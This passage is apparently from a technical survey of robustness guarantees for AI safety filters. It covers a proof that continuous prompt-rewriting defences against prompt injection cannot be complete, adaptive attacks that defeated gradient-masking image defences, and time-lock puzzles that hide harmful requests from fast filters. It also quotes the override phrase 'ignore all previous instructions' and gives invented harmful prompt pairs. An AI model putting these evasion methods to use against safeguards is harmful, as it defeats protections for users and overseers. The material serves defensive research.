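Later work has relaxed several of these conditions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to data with weaker concentration, more varied mixtures, networks with several outputs, and training examples that depend on one another. Das and others extended the law from squared error to common classification losses, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

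Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that inputs lie in a bounded region. Their bound is therefore weaker, of order √(n/p), without the factor d. They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for any function, however many parameters it has, but it matters only when the number of examples is exponential in the dimension.

The bounds of Wu and colleagues apply to embedded text of limited length, because it lies in a bounded region, but they constrain little. For a classifier with a billion parameters and 100,000 training prompts, √(n/p) is 0.01. The stronger law could matter more, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,000 numbers each has a dimension d of four million. But that law requires isoperimetry, which none of these papers establishes for text. Prompts on different topics in different languages may form many separate clusters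 with little regularity inside them.

The law also applies only to a model that fits the noise in its training data, which developers can control. Preference data contain a lot of noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when one answer is two points better than another, people still choose the worse one 12% of the time. A reward model that reproduces each of those choices must separate answers by their accidental details, which makes it steep. If it instead predicts an 88% preference for the better answer without fitting the individual exceptions, the law places no lower limit on its Lipschitz constant.

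## The proof that continuous prompt rewriting cannot be complete

A system that detects a harmful prompt can rewrite it instead of blocking it, then pass the new version to the language model. This is one defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rewriting rule can meet three modest-sounding requirements at once. One of the three is continuity, so the result looks like an argument for discontinuous defences.

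### The three requirements

Let f be a score for how harmful the model's response to a prompt is, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold t. Bhatt and colleagues assume that f is continuous. The defence is a function D that turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x), which the model receives instead. They consider three properties:

- D is continuous if, like f, it never jumps.
- D preserves utility if D(x) = x for every safe prompt, so that harmless requests reach the model unaltered.
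- D is complete if f(D(x)) < t for every prompt, so that the model only ever receives safe ones.

Suppose that prompts are points on the line from 0 to 1, that each prompt x has score f(x) = x, and that the threshold is 0.6. A defence D that preserves utility leaves every prompt below 0.6 unchanged, so D(x) approaches 0.6 as x approaches 0.6 from below. If D is continuous, then D(0.6) = 0.6. The score of that output is 0.6, which isn't below the threshold, so D is not complete. A discontinuous defence can avoid this by leaving every prompt below 0.6 unchanged and sending every prompt from 0.6 upwards to 0.

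The same argument works wherever a continuous path joins a safe prompt to an unsafe one. Let z be the first point on the path, starting from the safe end, where the score reaches t. Every earlier point is safe, so D leaves it unchanged. These points come arbitrarily close to z, so by continuity D must leave z unchanged too. The model then receives z, whose score is exactly t. Bhatt and colleagues prove a slightly more general version and verify it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

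A defence can have any two of the three properties. The jumping defence above is complete and preserves utility. A defence that replaces every prompt with the same harmless one is continuous and complete, but useless. A defence that leaves every prompt unchanged is continuous and preserves utility.

### How much gets through

The theorem guarantees only one failure. On the line, a defence could leave safe prompts unchanged and map every x above 0.6 to 1.2 − x, so that 0.61 becomes 0.59 and 0.9 becomes 0.3. This defence is continuous and fails only at exactly 0.6. The model's behaviour at that threshold may also be benign. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, a web page that accompanies the paper, acknowledges that the theorem has little practical importance in that case.

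The result also depends on leaving safe scores unchanged. If the defence may lower them by up to 0.01, it can replace every x above 0.59 with 0.59, which is both continuous and complete. Bhatt and colleagues write that the impossibility still holds under this relaxation, but they prove only that if safe scores may change by up to ε, some prompt at the threshold still scores at least t − ε after rewriting. In the example, that bound is 0.59, which is safe.

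Two stronger results describe what happens near z. Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L and D has Lipschitz constant K. A prompt at distance δ from z must end up within Kδ of z, because D leaves z where it is. Its score after rewriting is therefore at least

t − LKδ.

With L = K = 1, a continuous defence can lower a score of 0.61 only as far as 0.59, while a discontinuous one can lower it to 0.

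Bhatt and colleagues also consider the band of prompts that score between t − ε and t. They prove that on a line this band is at least ε/(2L) long, and they remark that smoother scores give wider bands. If f has a slope of 1, the prompts that score between 0.5 and 0.6 occupy a stretch of length 0.1, but with a slope of 10 they occupy only 0.01. Every prompt in the band is safe, and the defence is designed to leave it unchanged. The wider band of a smooth score therefore does harm only if the score is inaccurate, since more prompts are then close enough to the threshold for an error to put them on the wrong side.

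*The Engineering Prescription*, another of the accompanying pages, recommends a smaller L. It says this narrows the band, but "band" there means LK, which limits how quickly rewriting can lower scores away from z. It also suggests using the certified radius m/L to monitor how close incoming prompts come to the threshold. So although the theorem is an argument against continuous rewriting, the page still recommends smooth scores.

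### When a whole region stays unsafe

The third result gives conditions under which many clearly unsafe prompts stay unsafe. A prompt at distance δ from z ends up within Kδ of z, so rewriting moves it by at most (K + 1)δ. Let ℓ be the largest change in score per unit of distance along the moves that the defence makes. Rewriting can then lower the prompt's score by at most ℓ(K + 1)δ, and every prompt with

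f(x) > t + ℓ(K + 1)δ

remains unsafe. If there is one such prompt, there is a whole region of them, because f is continuous.

For example, suppose harm rises by 10 per unit in one direction and by 1 per unit in another, and the defence moves prompts only in the second direction. Let K = 1. A prompt 0.01 from z in the steep direction scores t + 0.1. The defence can move it by at most 0.02, which lowers its score by at most 0.02, so the prompt stays unsafe.

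A better defence would move the prompt back in the steep direction. ℓ would then be as large as L and the theorem's region would be empty, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. The region is also empty for f(x) = x on the line, where the steep direction is the only one available. The third result therefore applies to defences that change features of a prompt that have little to do with its harm. A rewriter that makes a dangerous request more polite is a plausible example.

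A designer can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by raising K. Once K reaches G/ℓ − 1, where G is the steepest slope of f at z, the theorem no longer identifies any prompt that must stay unsafe. In the example this happens at about K = 9. *Defense Dilemma (K*)* describes a drawback of raising K, a wider band of prompts near z that the defence barely alters. The inequality doesn't support this. Since t − LKδ falls as K rises, a larger K allows the defence to lower scores more at any given distance from z.

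### Real prompts are discrete

Text has no continuous paths, so the main theorem does not apply to it directly. Under edit distance, every rewriting rule is continuous, including one that replaces all harmful prompts with "Hello". Bhatt and colleagues give two replies. *From Discrete to Continuous* illustrates them with four prompts that score 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, and a threshold of 0.50.

One reply is a theorem about finite sets. If a defence D is complete and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it must give the same output for at least two different inputs. For any unsafe prompt u, completeness makes D(u) safe, so the defence leaves D(u) unchanged when given it as input. The defence therefore outputs D(u) for both u and D(u), which are different prompts because u is unsafe and D(u) is safe. In the example, the defence could turn the prompts at 0.76 and 0.95 into the one at 0.30.

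This result is much weaker than the main theorem, since it allows a complete defence and only describes a drawback of having one. The model receives the same input for an attack as for the harmless prompt that replaced it, so any system that logs attacks has to inspect the prompt before it is rewritten. Bhatt and colleagues say that such a defence works by merging inputs, and they don't count this as a failure.

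The other reply is that any finite table of scores extends to a continuous score on a connected space, where the main theorem holds, but the prompt that gets through may exist only in that larger space. For example, we can place the four prompts on a line at positions equal to their scores and define a defence D with D(x) = x up to 0.50. D(x) then falls steadily to 0.30 as x rises to 0.76, and stays at 0.30 after that. This defence is continuous, leaves both safe prompts unchanged and makes both unsafe ones safe. It fails only at position 0.50, where there is no prompt.

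*Formal Framework* argues that production systems are "effectively continuous" because their classifiers compute a continuous logit and their rewriters work on embeddings. But a filter's decision still jumps at its threshold, and a rewriter that outputs text has to jump from one wording to another, since there are no sentences in between. The paper also lists defences that its theorems do not cover, including hard blocklists, output filters and systems that can refuse a prompt. Many deployed safeguards are of these kinds.

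### The experiments

To test the theory, Bhatt and colleagues used a kind of map that *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes. The map is a 25 × 25 grid. One axis measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other measures how much authority the prompt invokes, for example by posing as an administrator. A search program generates prompts, a language model assigns each one to a cell, and the program keeps the prompt in each cell that drew the most harmful response. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, the search filled 82 cells, and 66 of them scored above the threshold of 0.5.

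The first test used a defence that leaves its input unchanged, so D(x) = x and ℓ = 0. With ℓ = 0, the theorem predicts that every cell with f(x) > t will stay unsafe. The cells that do stay unsafe are those with f(D(x)) > t, which is the same set. The 66 predicted cells therefore had to match the 66 observed ones, whatever the data.

In one test, Bhatt and colleagues used a smooth defence that did move prompts. They fitted a smooth surface to the map and shifted each cell almost at right angles to the direction in which harm fell fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. The test is weak, though, because shifts in that direction do little to reduce harm. The defence also moved all 82 cells, including the safe ones, which violated the theorem's requirement that safe prompts stay unchanged.

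They also tried jumping defences that could move a cell by a limited number of grid steps. With a limit of one step, 55 cells remained unsafe. The number fell to 29 with three steps, 3 with five and zero with eight. This agrees with the theory, which allows a jumping defence to be complete. But these defences could read every cell's harm off the map, whereas a real defence would have to estimate it. They also swapped the prompt for whichever one the search had stored in the new cell, possibly on another subject, rather than rewriting it.

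The map gives little evidence that harm is continuous. Its measured Lipschitz constant was 23.6, which allows the score to change by about 0.95, almost its entire range from 0 to 1, in a single grid step of 0.04. The main theorem implies that some prompt scores exactly at the threshold, but the closest boundary cell was 0.375 away from the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this gap to the coarseness of the grid and expect it to vanish on a finer one, but a score that jumps would leave a gap on any grid.

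Munshi and colleagues tested three real defences on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Of the cells that were unsafe without a defence, 76.5% stayed unsafe with a perplexity filter (which screens out improbable wording), 70.0% with a program that paraphrased prompts, and 27.3% with one that rewrote them according to a set of principles. The last figure overstates the improvement because the map had only about 117 filled cells with that rewriter in place, compared with 394 before. Most of the cells that no longer counted as unsafe were therefore empty, not shown to be safe.

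They report that none of these results violated the bound t − LKδ, but no result could have. Scores on their scale can't be negative, and with their estimates of 6.75 for L and at least 13 for K, the bound drops below zero at a distance of 0.006, about a seventh of a grid step. The experiment shows that three defences were incomplete. It can't show that continuity was the reason, and perplexity filters are usually discontinuous because they reject prompts outright.

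### Jumping requires knowing where

The discontinuous defence on the line is complete only because it can identify which prompts score 0.6 or more. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can be infeasible for any fast filter, continuous or not. The attacker hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computation to solve. The language model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a much faster filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

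Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that can edit prompts as well as reject them. Both results rest on cryptographic assumptions, and Ball and colleagues concede that the language models in their proofs are contrived. The proofs show that there are models for which every fast filter fails, but they don't establish how well filters can work for ordinary models.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that discontinuous rewriters can work fairly well. DataFilter is a small language model that takes the user's instruction and the untrusted data, deletes any injected commands, and returns the rest of the data. For example, it should delete "ignore all previous instructions" from an email but keep the to-do items. Deleting a whole sentence is a discontinuous change, so the continuity theorem doesn't cover it. On average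 across several benchmarks, DataFilter cut the success rate of attacks from over 40% to about 2% and reduced the system's usefulness by about 1%. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that use an algorithm to optimise the injected text, and they expect that the most sophisticated attacks may still succeed.

Forbidden content is much easier to recognise when it can be written as a short list. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a filter that searched the model's answers for a fixed set of secret strings. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the comparison eventually failed. The filter is completely discontinuous, since changing one character turns a match into a non-match, but it also had an exact list of what to block, which nobody has for harmful requests in general.

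## Experiments with smooth and discontinuous image classifiers

Researchers have tested both smooth and discontinuous classifiers on images for years, because the distance between two images is easy to define. A single number can limit how much an attacker may change an image. If that limit is low enough, the image still looks the same to people, so any change in the classifier's answer is a mistake.

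Tests of smooth and discontinuous classifiers usually set different limits on how much an attacker can change a picture. Tests of Lipschitz networks usually limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures to 36/255, or about 0.14, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. This allows an attacker to change one colour value by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about two thirds of a step each. The tests that broke the discontinuous classifiers allowed a change of eight steps in every value at once. Such a change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, twelve times the usual limit for Lipschitz networks, so a network that passes the first kind of test may still fail the second.

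### Training a large network with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Orthogonal matrices keep a network's Lipschitz bound tight, but training them takes a lot of computation. An ordinary training step subtracts a small matrix from the weights, and the result is no longer orthogonal. Earlier work on Lipschitz networks instead trained an unrestricted matrix and converted it into an orthogonal or nearly orthogonal one at every step, often with matrix inverses or Fourier transforms. According to Hu and colleagues, most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping.

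LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters. Training keeps each weight matrix orthogonal by rotating it instead of subtracting from it. Each step multiplies the matrix by exp(A), where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so the product is orthogonal too. In two dimensions, the only nonzero entries of A are an angle θ and its negative, and exp(A) is a rotation by θ.

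Computing a matrix exponential exactly is slow, but large networks learn in small steps, so the first few terms of the series

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

are nearly enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, stopping after A²/2 lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. A hundred thousand such steps would add up to 1%, which would undermine the guarantee. Hu and colleagues therefore replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

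An image network must also combine information from neighbouring positions. Most do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (one of the grids of numbers that a layer computes) preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the grid and possibly flip the sign of every value.

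LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. In each block, a quarter of the channels move by one position, split equally among up, down, left and right, and the rest stay in place. Without any shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel reduced it to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had originally been.

The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others alone. This looks cruder than the sorting that Béthune and colleagues used, but an orthogonal matrix can turn one into the other. Take two numbers a and b, rotate them into (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, take the absolute value of the first, and rotate back. The results are

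(a + b + |a − b|)/2 and (a + b − |a − b|)/2,

which are the larger and the smaller of the two numbers.

One pass through the network gives both an answer and a certificate, whereas randomised smoothing needs thousands of passes per image. Hu and colleagues left out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

### What scale has bought

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably continues to classify correctly under any change within a stated radius. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and BRONet, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the networks also trained on AI-generated images.

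| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt has the highest scores, but the size of its lead in certified accuracy depends on which version of BRONet it is compared with. LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, and its certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher when neither model uses generated images. Its lead over the version of BRONet that uses them is half a point.

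The gain is larger at a radius of 1, for which Hu and colleagues trained a separate model. It reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. But the same architecture loses 16 points of clean accuracy when trained for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255.

Ordinary networks are still far more accurate than smooth ones on unaltered photographs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used a standard ImageNet network with 78.0% accuracy. BRONet was about 26 points behind that network and LipNeXt is 21 points behind, so LipNeXt has closed roughly a fifth of the gap. The best ordinary networks have since passed 90% with much more training data, so LipNeXt trails them by more than 30 points.

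Larger networks would probably help, but slowly. In experiments on 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened the network until it had 16 times as many parameters. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, less than two points per doubling of parameters. On all of ImageNet, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at that radius and 0.9 at a radius of 36/255. Adding layers stopped helping at about 64.

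On CIFAR-10, the smaller collection, Lipschitz-limited networks now have almost the same clean accuracy as ordinary ones. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated pictures, reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.0% clean accuracy for ResNet-18, a common and much smaller network, without any Lipschitz limit or generated pictures. A wider ordinary network tested by Athalye and colleagues reached 95%.

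On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised its clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at the larger radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images raised that certified accuracy to 54.9%, and doubling the parameters again added only 0.9 points. These results fit Prach and Lampert's argument that well-designed Lipschitz networks are now limited more by data than by expressive power. They also show that size doesn't explain all of LipNeXt's progress.

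### Choosing the Lipschitz constant

LipNeXt fixes the Lipschitz constant at 1. Chiron and colleagues instead ask which constant makes a network's confidence accurate. A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Calibration would be useful in a safety filter because an operator could block prompts that are more likely than not to be harmful by setting the threshold at 0.5.

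A low Lipschitz constant limits the margin between class scores, so it can make a network underconfident even when all its answers are right. Suppose two pictures of different classes are a distance d apart. In a network with Lipschitz constant L, the difference between the two class scores can change by at most √2 × L × d from one picture to the other. If the network is equally confident about both pictures, the margin on each is at most half that amount. With d = 1 and L = 1, the maximum margin is 0.71, which corresponds to a confidence of 67%. With L = 32, it is 22.6, which is too large to limit confidence in practice.

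Chiron and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different limits on L. In their results below, calibration error is average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative number means underconfidence. The attack column gives accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with changes to each image limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

| Limit on L | Clean accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
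|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | −23.0 | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | −13.5 | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | −3.2 | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | +1.5 | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | +5.5 | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| None | 93.0% | +4.7 | 0.3% | none |
| None, adversarial training | 87.0% | +7.6 | 61.9% | none |

The lowest constant does not give the most robust network. Tightening the limit on the constant from 4 to 1 lowers both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, because the network gets many more pictures wrong even without an attack.

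The certificates at high constants are probably very pessimistic. With a limit of 128, the network has almost no certified accuracy at a distance of 0.14, yet it classifies a third of the pictures correctly when a strong attack can move them by up to 0.5. An attack can miss errors, though, so this doesn't prove that those pictures are safe.

Adversarial training did best against the attack. This method repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered pictures correctly. The resulting network kept 61.9% accuracy, ten points more than any Lipschitz network in the table. But it has no certificate, so a better attack could lower that figure. A developer who chooses a Lipschitz network therefore gives up some measured robustness for a proof.

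Chiron and colleagues adjust the limit on L during training to calibrate the network's confidence. They set aside a tenth of the training pictures. After each pass through the rest, they find the number T for which dividing the network's scores by T would make its confidence on the held-out pictures as accurate as possible. They then divide the limit on L by T. This lowers the limit if the network is overconfident (T above 1) and raises it if the network is underconfident (T below 1).

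On CIFAR-10, the limit settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The final value depends on the task and the amount of data, and with only 1,000 training images it was near 5. The calibrated network had 86.6% clean accuracy but 34.5% certified accuracy, about half the certified accuracy achieved with a limit of 4. Chiron and colleagues changed the loss to require a larger margin, which raised certified accuracy to 63.1% and kept the calibration error low but reduced clean accuracy to 76.9%.

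A simpler way to calibrate a network is to divide its scores by T once, after training. This changes neither its decisions nor its certified radii. Chiron and colleagues compared their method with networks that had not been corrected this way, so their results show that training can produce calibrated confidence directly, but not that calibrated confidence requires a high Lipschitz constant.

### Thermometer encoding

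While some researchers made classifiers smoother, others made them jump on purpose, to leave attackers without a usable gradient.

Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, makes a classifier discontinuous at its input. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that, like a thermometer, fills up as the value rises. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains the reasoning behind the method with the example of 0.72 and 0.75, which get the same code, so a change within a level has no effect.

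That protection is weaker than it sounds, because the standard attack on CIFAR-10 may change each value by up to 0.031. With ten levels, more than half of all possible values lie within that distance of a step, so an attacker can flip one of their digits. The remaining protection comes from the missing gradient, since the attacker still needs to know which of the thousands of available digits to flip.

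Buckman and colleagues designed an attack for the encoded pictures, and their network kept 50% accuracy under it. Adding adversarial training against this attack raised accuracy to 80%. Athalye and colleagues report that an ordinary adversarially trained network keeps about 47% accuracy under strong attacks, so 80% looked like a large advance.

Athalye and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. They ran each picture through the real network, steps included, to get its output, but computed the gradient as if each step were a gentle ramp. The resulting direction was slightly wrong at every move but good enough over many moves. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0% without adversarial training, and from 80% to 30% with it.

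The second result is worse than what adversarial training achieves on an ordinary network. Athalye and colleagues explain that the defended network was trained against a weak attack and so did not become robust to a strong one. Adversarial training relies on the designers' search for errors, and the discontinuity had interfered with that search.

Athalye and colleagues examined thermometer encoding and eight other defences from the same 2018 conference. Seven of the nine depended on gradient masking. Some used discontinuities, some used randomness, and some used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below what their designers had claimed.

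### Signs that a defence only masks gradients

Athalye and colleagues also describe symptoms that can reveal the problem before anyone has found a working attack. In each case, an attacker with less information or less freedom does better than one with more, or extra freedom doesn't help.

An attacker who sees the whole network can do everything an outsider can, so an outsider's attack should never work better. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its designers' own results. Images built to fool a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access lowered it only to 80%. The full-access attack must therefore have missed some of the classifier's errors.

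Random guessing should not find mistakes that a gradient-based attack misses, and many small steps should work better than one large step. Allowing larger changes should also make an attack more successful. With no limit on the changes, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. If some pictures still resist, the attack is faulty. None of these checks can prove that a defence is sound, and Athalye and colleagues note that the checks may not catch every case of masking.

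### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, knew about these failures but argued that earlier defences had only hidden gradients that an attacker could still approximate. They proposed a network with jumps so dense that it would have no useful gradient. They described their aim as making a network's errors evasive rather than eliminating them.

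The discontinuous classifiers replaced the usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest numbers in a layer and sets the others to zero. Suppose a layer outputs 0.51 and 0.50, k is 1, and the next layer multiplies the first number by 4 and the second by −4. Only the first number is kept, so the result is 2.04. If a tiny change to the picture swaps the two numbers, only the second is kept and the result is −2.04. In a wide network with many layers, almost any change to the picture causes some swaps, and each swap can cause others in later layers.

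Such a network can still learn. Xiao and colleagues argue that this is because the jumps, though dense as the picture changes, are sparse as the weights change. Different pictures activate mostly different sets of neurons, so a small update to the weights changes which neurons are active for only a few pictures at a time, and the total error over the training pictures changes almost smoothly.

They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against several gradient-based attacks that could change each input value by at most 0.031. With ordinary training, its lowest accuracy across the attacks was 13.1%, compared with 0% for the same network with the usual activation function. With adversarial training, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%. They doubted that the ramp trick would work on their network, because the errors from approximating every layer would accumulate.

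Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose this defence as one of thirteen to attack because it masked gradients so deliberately. They first ran a standard gradient-based attack for 400 steps, up from the original 40 or fewer. The error jumped up and down without any trend, and the attack seemed to succeed only by luck. When they plotted the network's scores, they found plateaus separated by sudden drops, and a change of less than 0.1% was enough to cross some of the drops. The gradient was correct on each plateau but gave no information about the next one.

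To measure the slope over a wider area, they made 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture at each step, computed the gradient for each copy and took the average. This cancelled out individual jumps and revealed the overall slope. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

| Defence | Adversarial training | Accuracy that the designers reported under attack | Accuracy after an adaptive attack |
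|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | no | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | yes | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners-take-all | no | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | yes | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Randomised smoothing uses the same kind of averaging to protect a classifier. If the defender leaves the classifier jagged, an attacker can smooth it instead and use the result to guide the attack. The jumps then give no protection and may add errors. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a jagged score can dip across the decision boundary where an ordinary network would have been correct by a safe margin.

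However, the attack needed about two million gradient computations per picture. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a network more robust. That is reasonable when the attacker has a copy of the network, but less convincing for a filter on a company's servers, where the attacker pays for every attempt and the company can detect someone making two million.

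### Attacks that need no gradient

Xiao and colleagues checked for masking with transfer attacks, which alter pictures to fool one network and then try them on another. These worked less well than the gradient-based attacks, which seemed to show that the defence wasn't merely making its errors harder to find. Tramèr and colleagues reply that transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same architecture can still differ a lot internally. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A defence can therefore pass this test without being robust.

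An attacker can make a closer copy of the target by querying it. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, labelled pictures with the defended classifier's outputs, trained an ordinary network on those labels, and then attacked that network using its gradients. The copy lacks any jumps in the original. They tested nine defences this way, including k-winners-take-all, and seven improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network.

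Other attacks use only the classifier's final label, without its scores or a copy of the model. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that such an attack can find misclassified images about as close to the original as those found by the best gradient-based attacks. It also worked against defensive distillation, which makes the gradients vanish. Flattening the score or making it discontinuous can't stop this attack if the labels stay the same, because the attack uses only the labels.

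Withholding the score still makes an attack slower. The attack by Brendel and colleagues needed more than a million queries per picture to run to completion on a large network, although far fewer were enough for changes that people could hardly see. Later work has reduced the number. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two candidate directions without first locating the decision boundary exactly along either. In tests on six image classifiers, it had higher success rates when the number of queries was limited.

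These results are evidence against adding discontinuities to a classifier instead of correcting its errors. They don't establish that every discontinuous classifier is weak, or how much safety a developer gains by revealing only a yes or no and limiting the number of attempts. They also don't show that a Lipschitz network would have passed the same tests. The attacks on thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all were allowed to change an image by about twelve times the distance that the usual certificate covers. Adversarial training has the best record of any defence at that distance, but it doesn't prove in advance that a classifier will resist attack.

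### What carries over to text

The lesson about gradient masking also applies to text. Text consists of discrete symbols, so no text classifier has a true gradient with respect to the characters. This is not a defence in itself. Thermometer encoding also made its input discrete, and attackers still found a usable direction by using a smooth substitute. An attacker with a copy of a text filter can do much the same with its embeddings. The warning signs of gradient masking have counterparts in text too. For example, if random rewording finds jailbreaks that a sophisticated search missed, the filter's good result against that search is little evidence that it is robust.

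Averaging also matters for reward models. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and 30% of a policy's answers pass. If a small change to the policy raises this share to 31%, the average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.31. The average over many random answers therefore shows whether a small change helps, even though each answer earns only 0 or 1. Since a policy in training samples its answers at random, jumps in the reward hide its mistakes only where nearly all the sampled answers get the same reward.

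The certified radii for images do not carry over to text, because a sentence has far fewer near-identical neighbours than a picture. An image certificate that allows a change of less than one brightness step per pixel value is still useful, since it covers an enormous number of these neighbours. In an embedding space, a radius of 36/255 might not reach any other sentence.

The attacker's task is also different. In the image tests, the altered picture has to stay close to a particular original, whereas a person who wants dangerous instructions can write any prompt that gets them. Certificates around the harmful prompts in a test set would stop slight variations on those prompts but would guarantee nothing about a newly written one.

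LipNeXt would also need changes to work on text. Its shifts could in principle move information along a sentence as they do across an image, and Hu and colleagues define them for sequences before extending them to images. But they experiment only on images, and they leave training on images paired with text to future work. Most current guardrails are language models that use attention, which LipNeXt omits.

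## Tests of guarantees for text safety classifiers

A certificate for an image limits how far the pixel values may move, but researchers haven't agreed on what a certificate for text should limit. Some count character edits, word substitutions or word deletions. Others measure the distance between the vectors that a classifier computes from two texts.

All of these measures can mislead in both directions, as some invented examples show.

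| Measure | Short distance, but the harm changes | Long distance, but the harm stays |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitutions | "How do I detect spyware on my wife's phone?" with "install" for "detect" (1 word) | "How do I install spyware on my wife's phone?" reworded as "What's the trick to secretly tracking my partner's mobile?" (8 of 9 words) |
| Character edits | "How do I build a bomb?" with "tomb" for "bomb" (1 character) | The bomb question with a hyphen after every letter (16 characters) |
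| Word deletions | "How do I make a fake grenade for the school play?" without "fake" (1 word) | A request for a working grenade, without the 300-word role-play in front of it (300 words) |
| Distance between vectors | A drug's slang name, unknown to the classifier, in place of a harmless word | The same dangerous request in a language that the classifier handles badly |

The distances in the last row depend on the classifier, so its entries are only likely cases. Pairs like those in the middle column keep an accurate filter's radii small. An attacker can use changes like those in the last column to move outside a radius while still making the same request.

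### Boxes around known harm

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, work with the classifier's vectors. A guardrail built on a language model turns the whole text into one vector x, and its last layer then computes

score = σ(w·x + b),

where training has fixed the weights w and the number b. Kezins and colleagues collect the vectors of texts known to be harmful and enclose them in a region. They then check whether the score is above the threshold everywhere in that region, including at points that no text in the collection produced.

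The simplest region is a box, which gives each coordinate i a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. Since σ rises with its input, the lowest score in the box occurs where w·x + b is lowest. Each coordinate contributes to that sum separately, so the minimum is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is 0, and the first coordinate runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1.5. The minimum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62, so every point in the box scores above a threshold of 0.5. If the second coordinate ran up to 3, the minimum would be −1 and the score 0.27, and the box would contain points that the filter allows. The calculation is exact. To keep the boxes tight, Kezins and colleagues first rotate the axes to line up with the data, and rotate w the same way so that no score changes.

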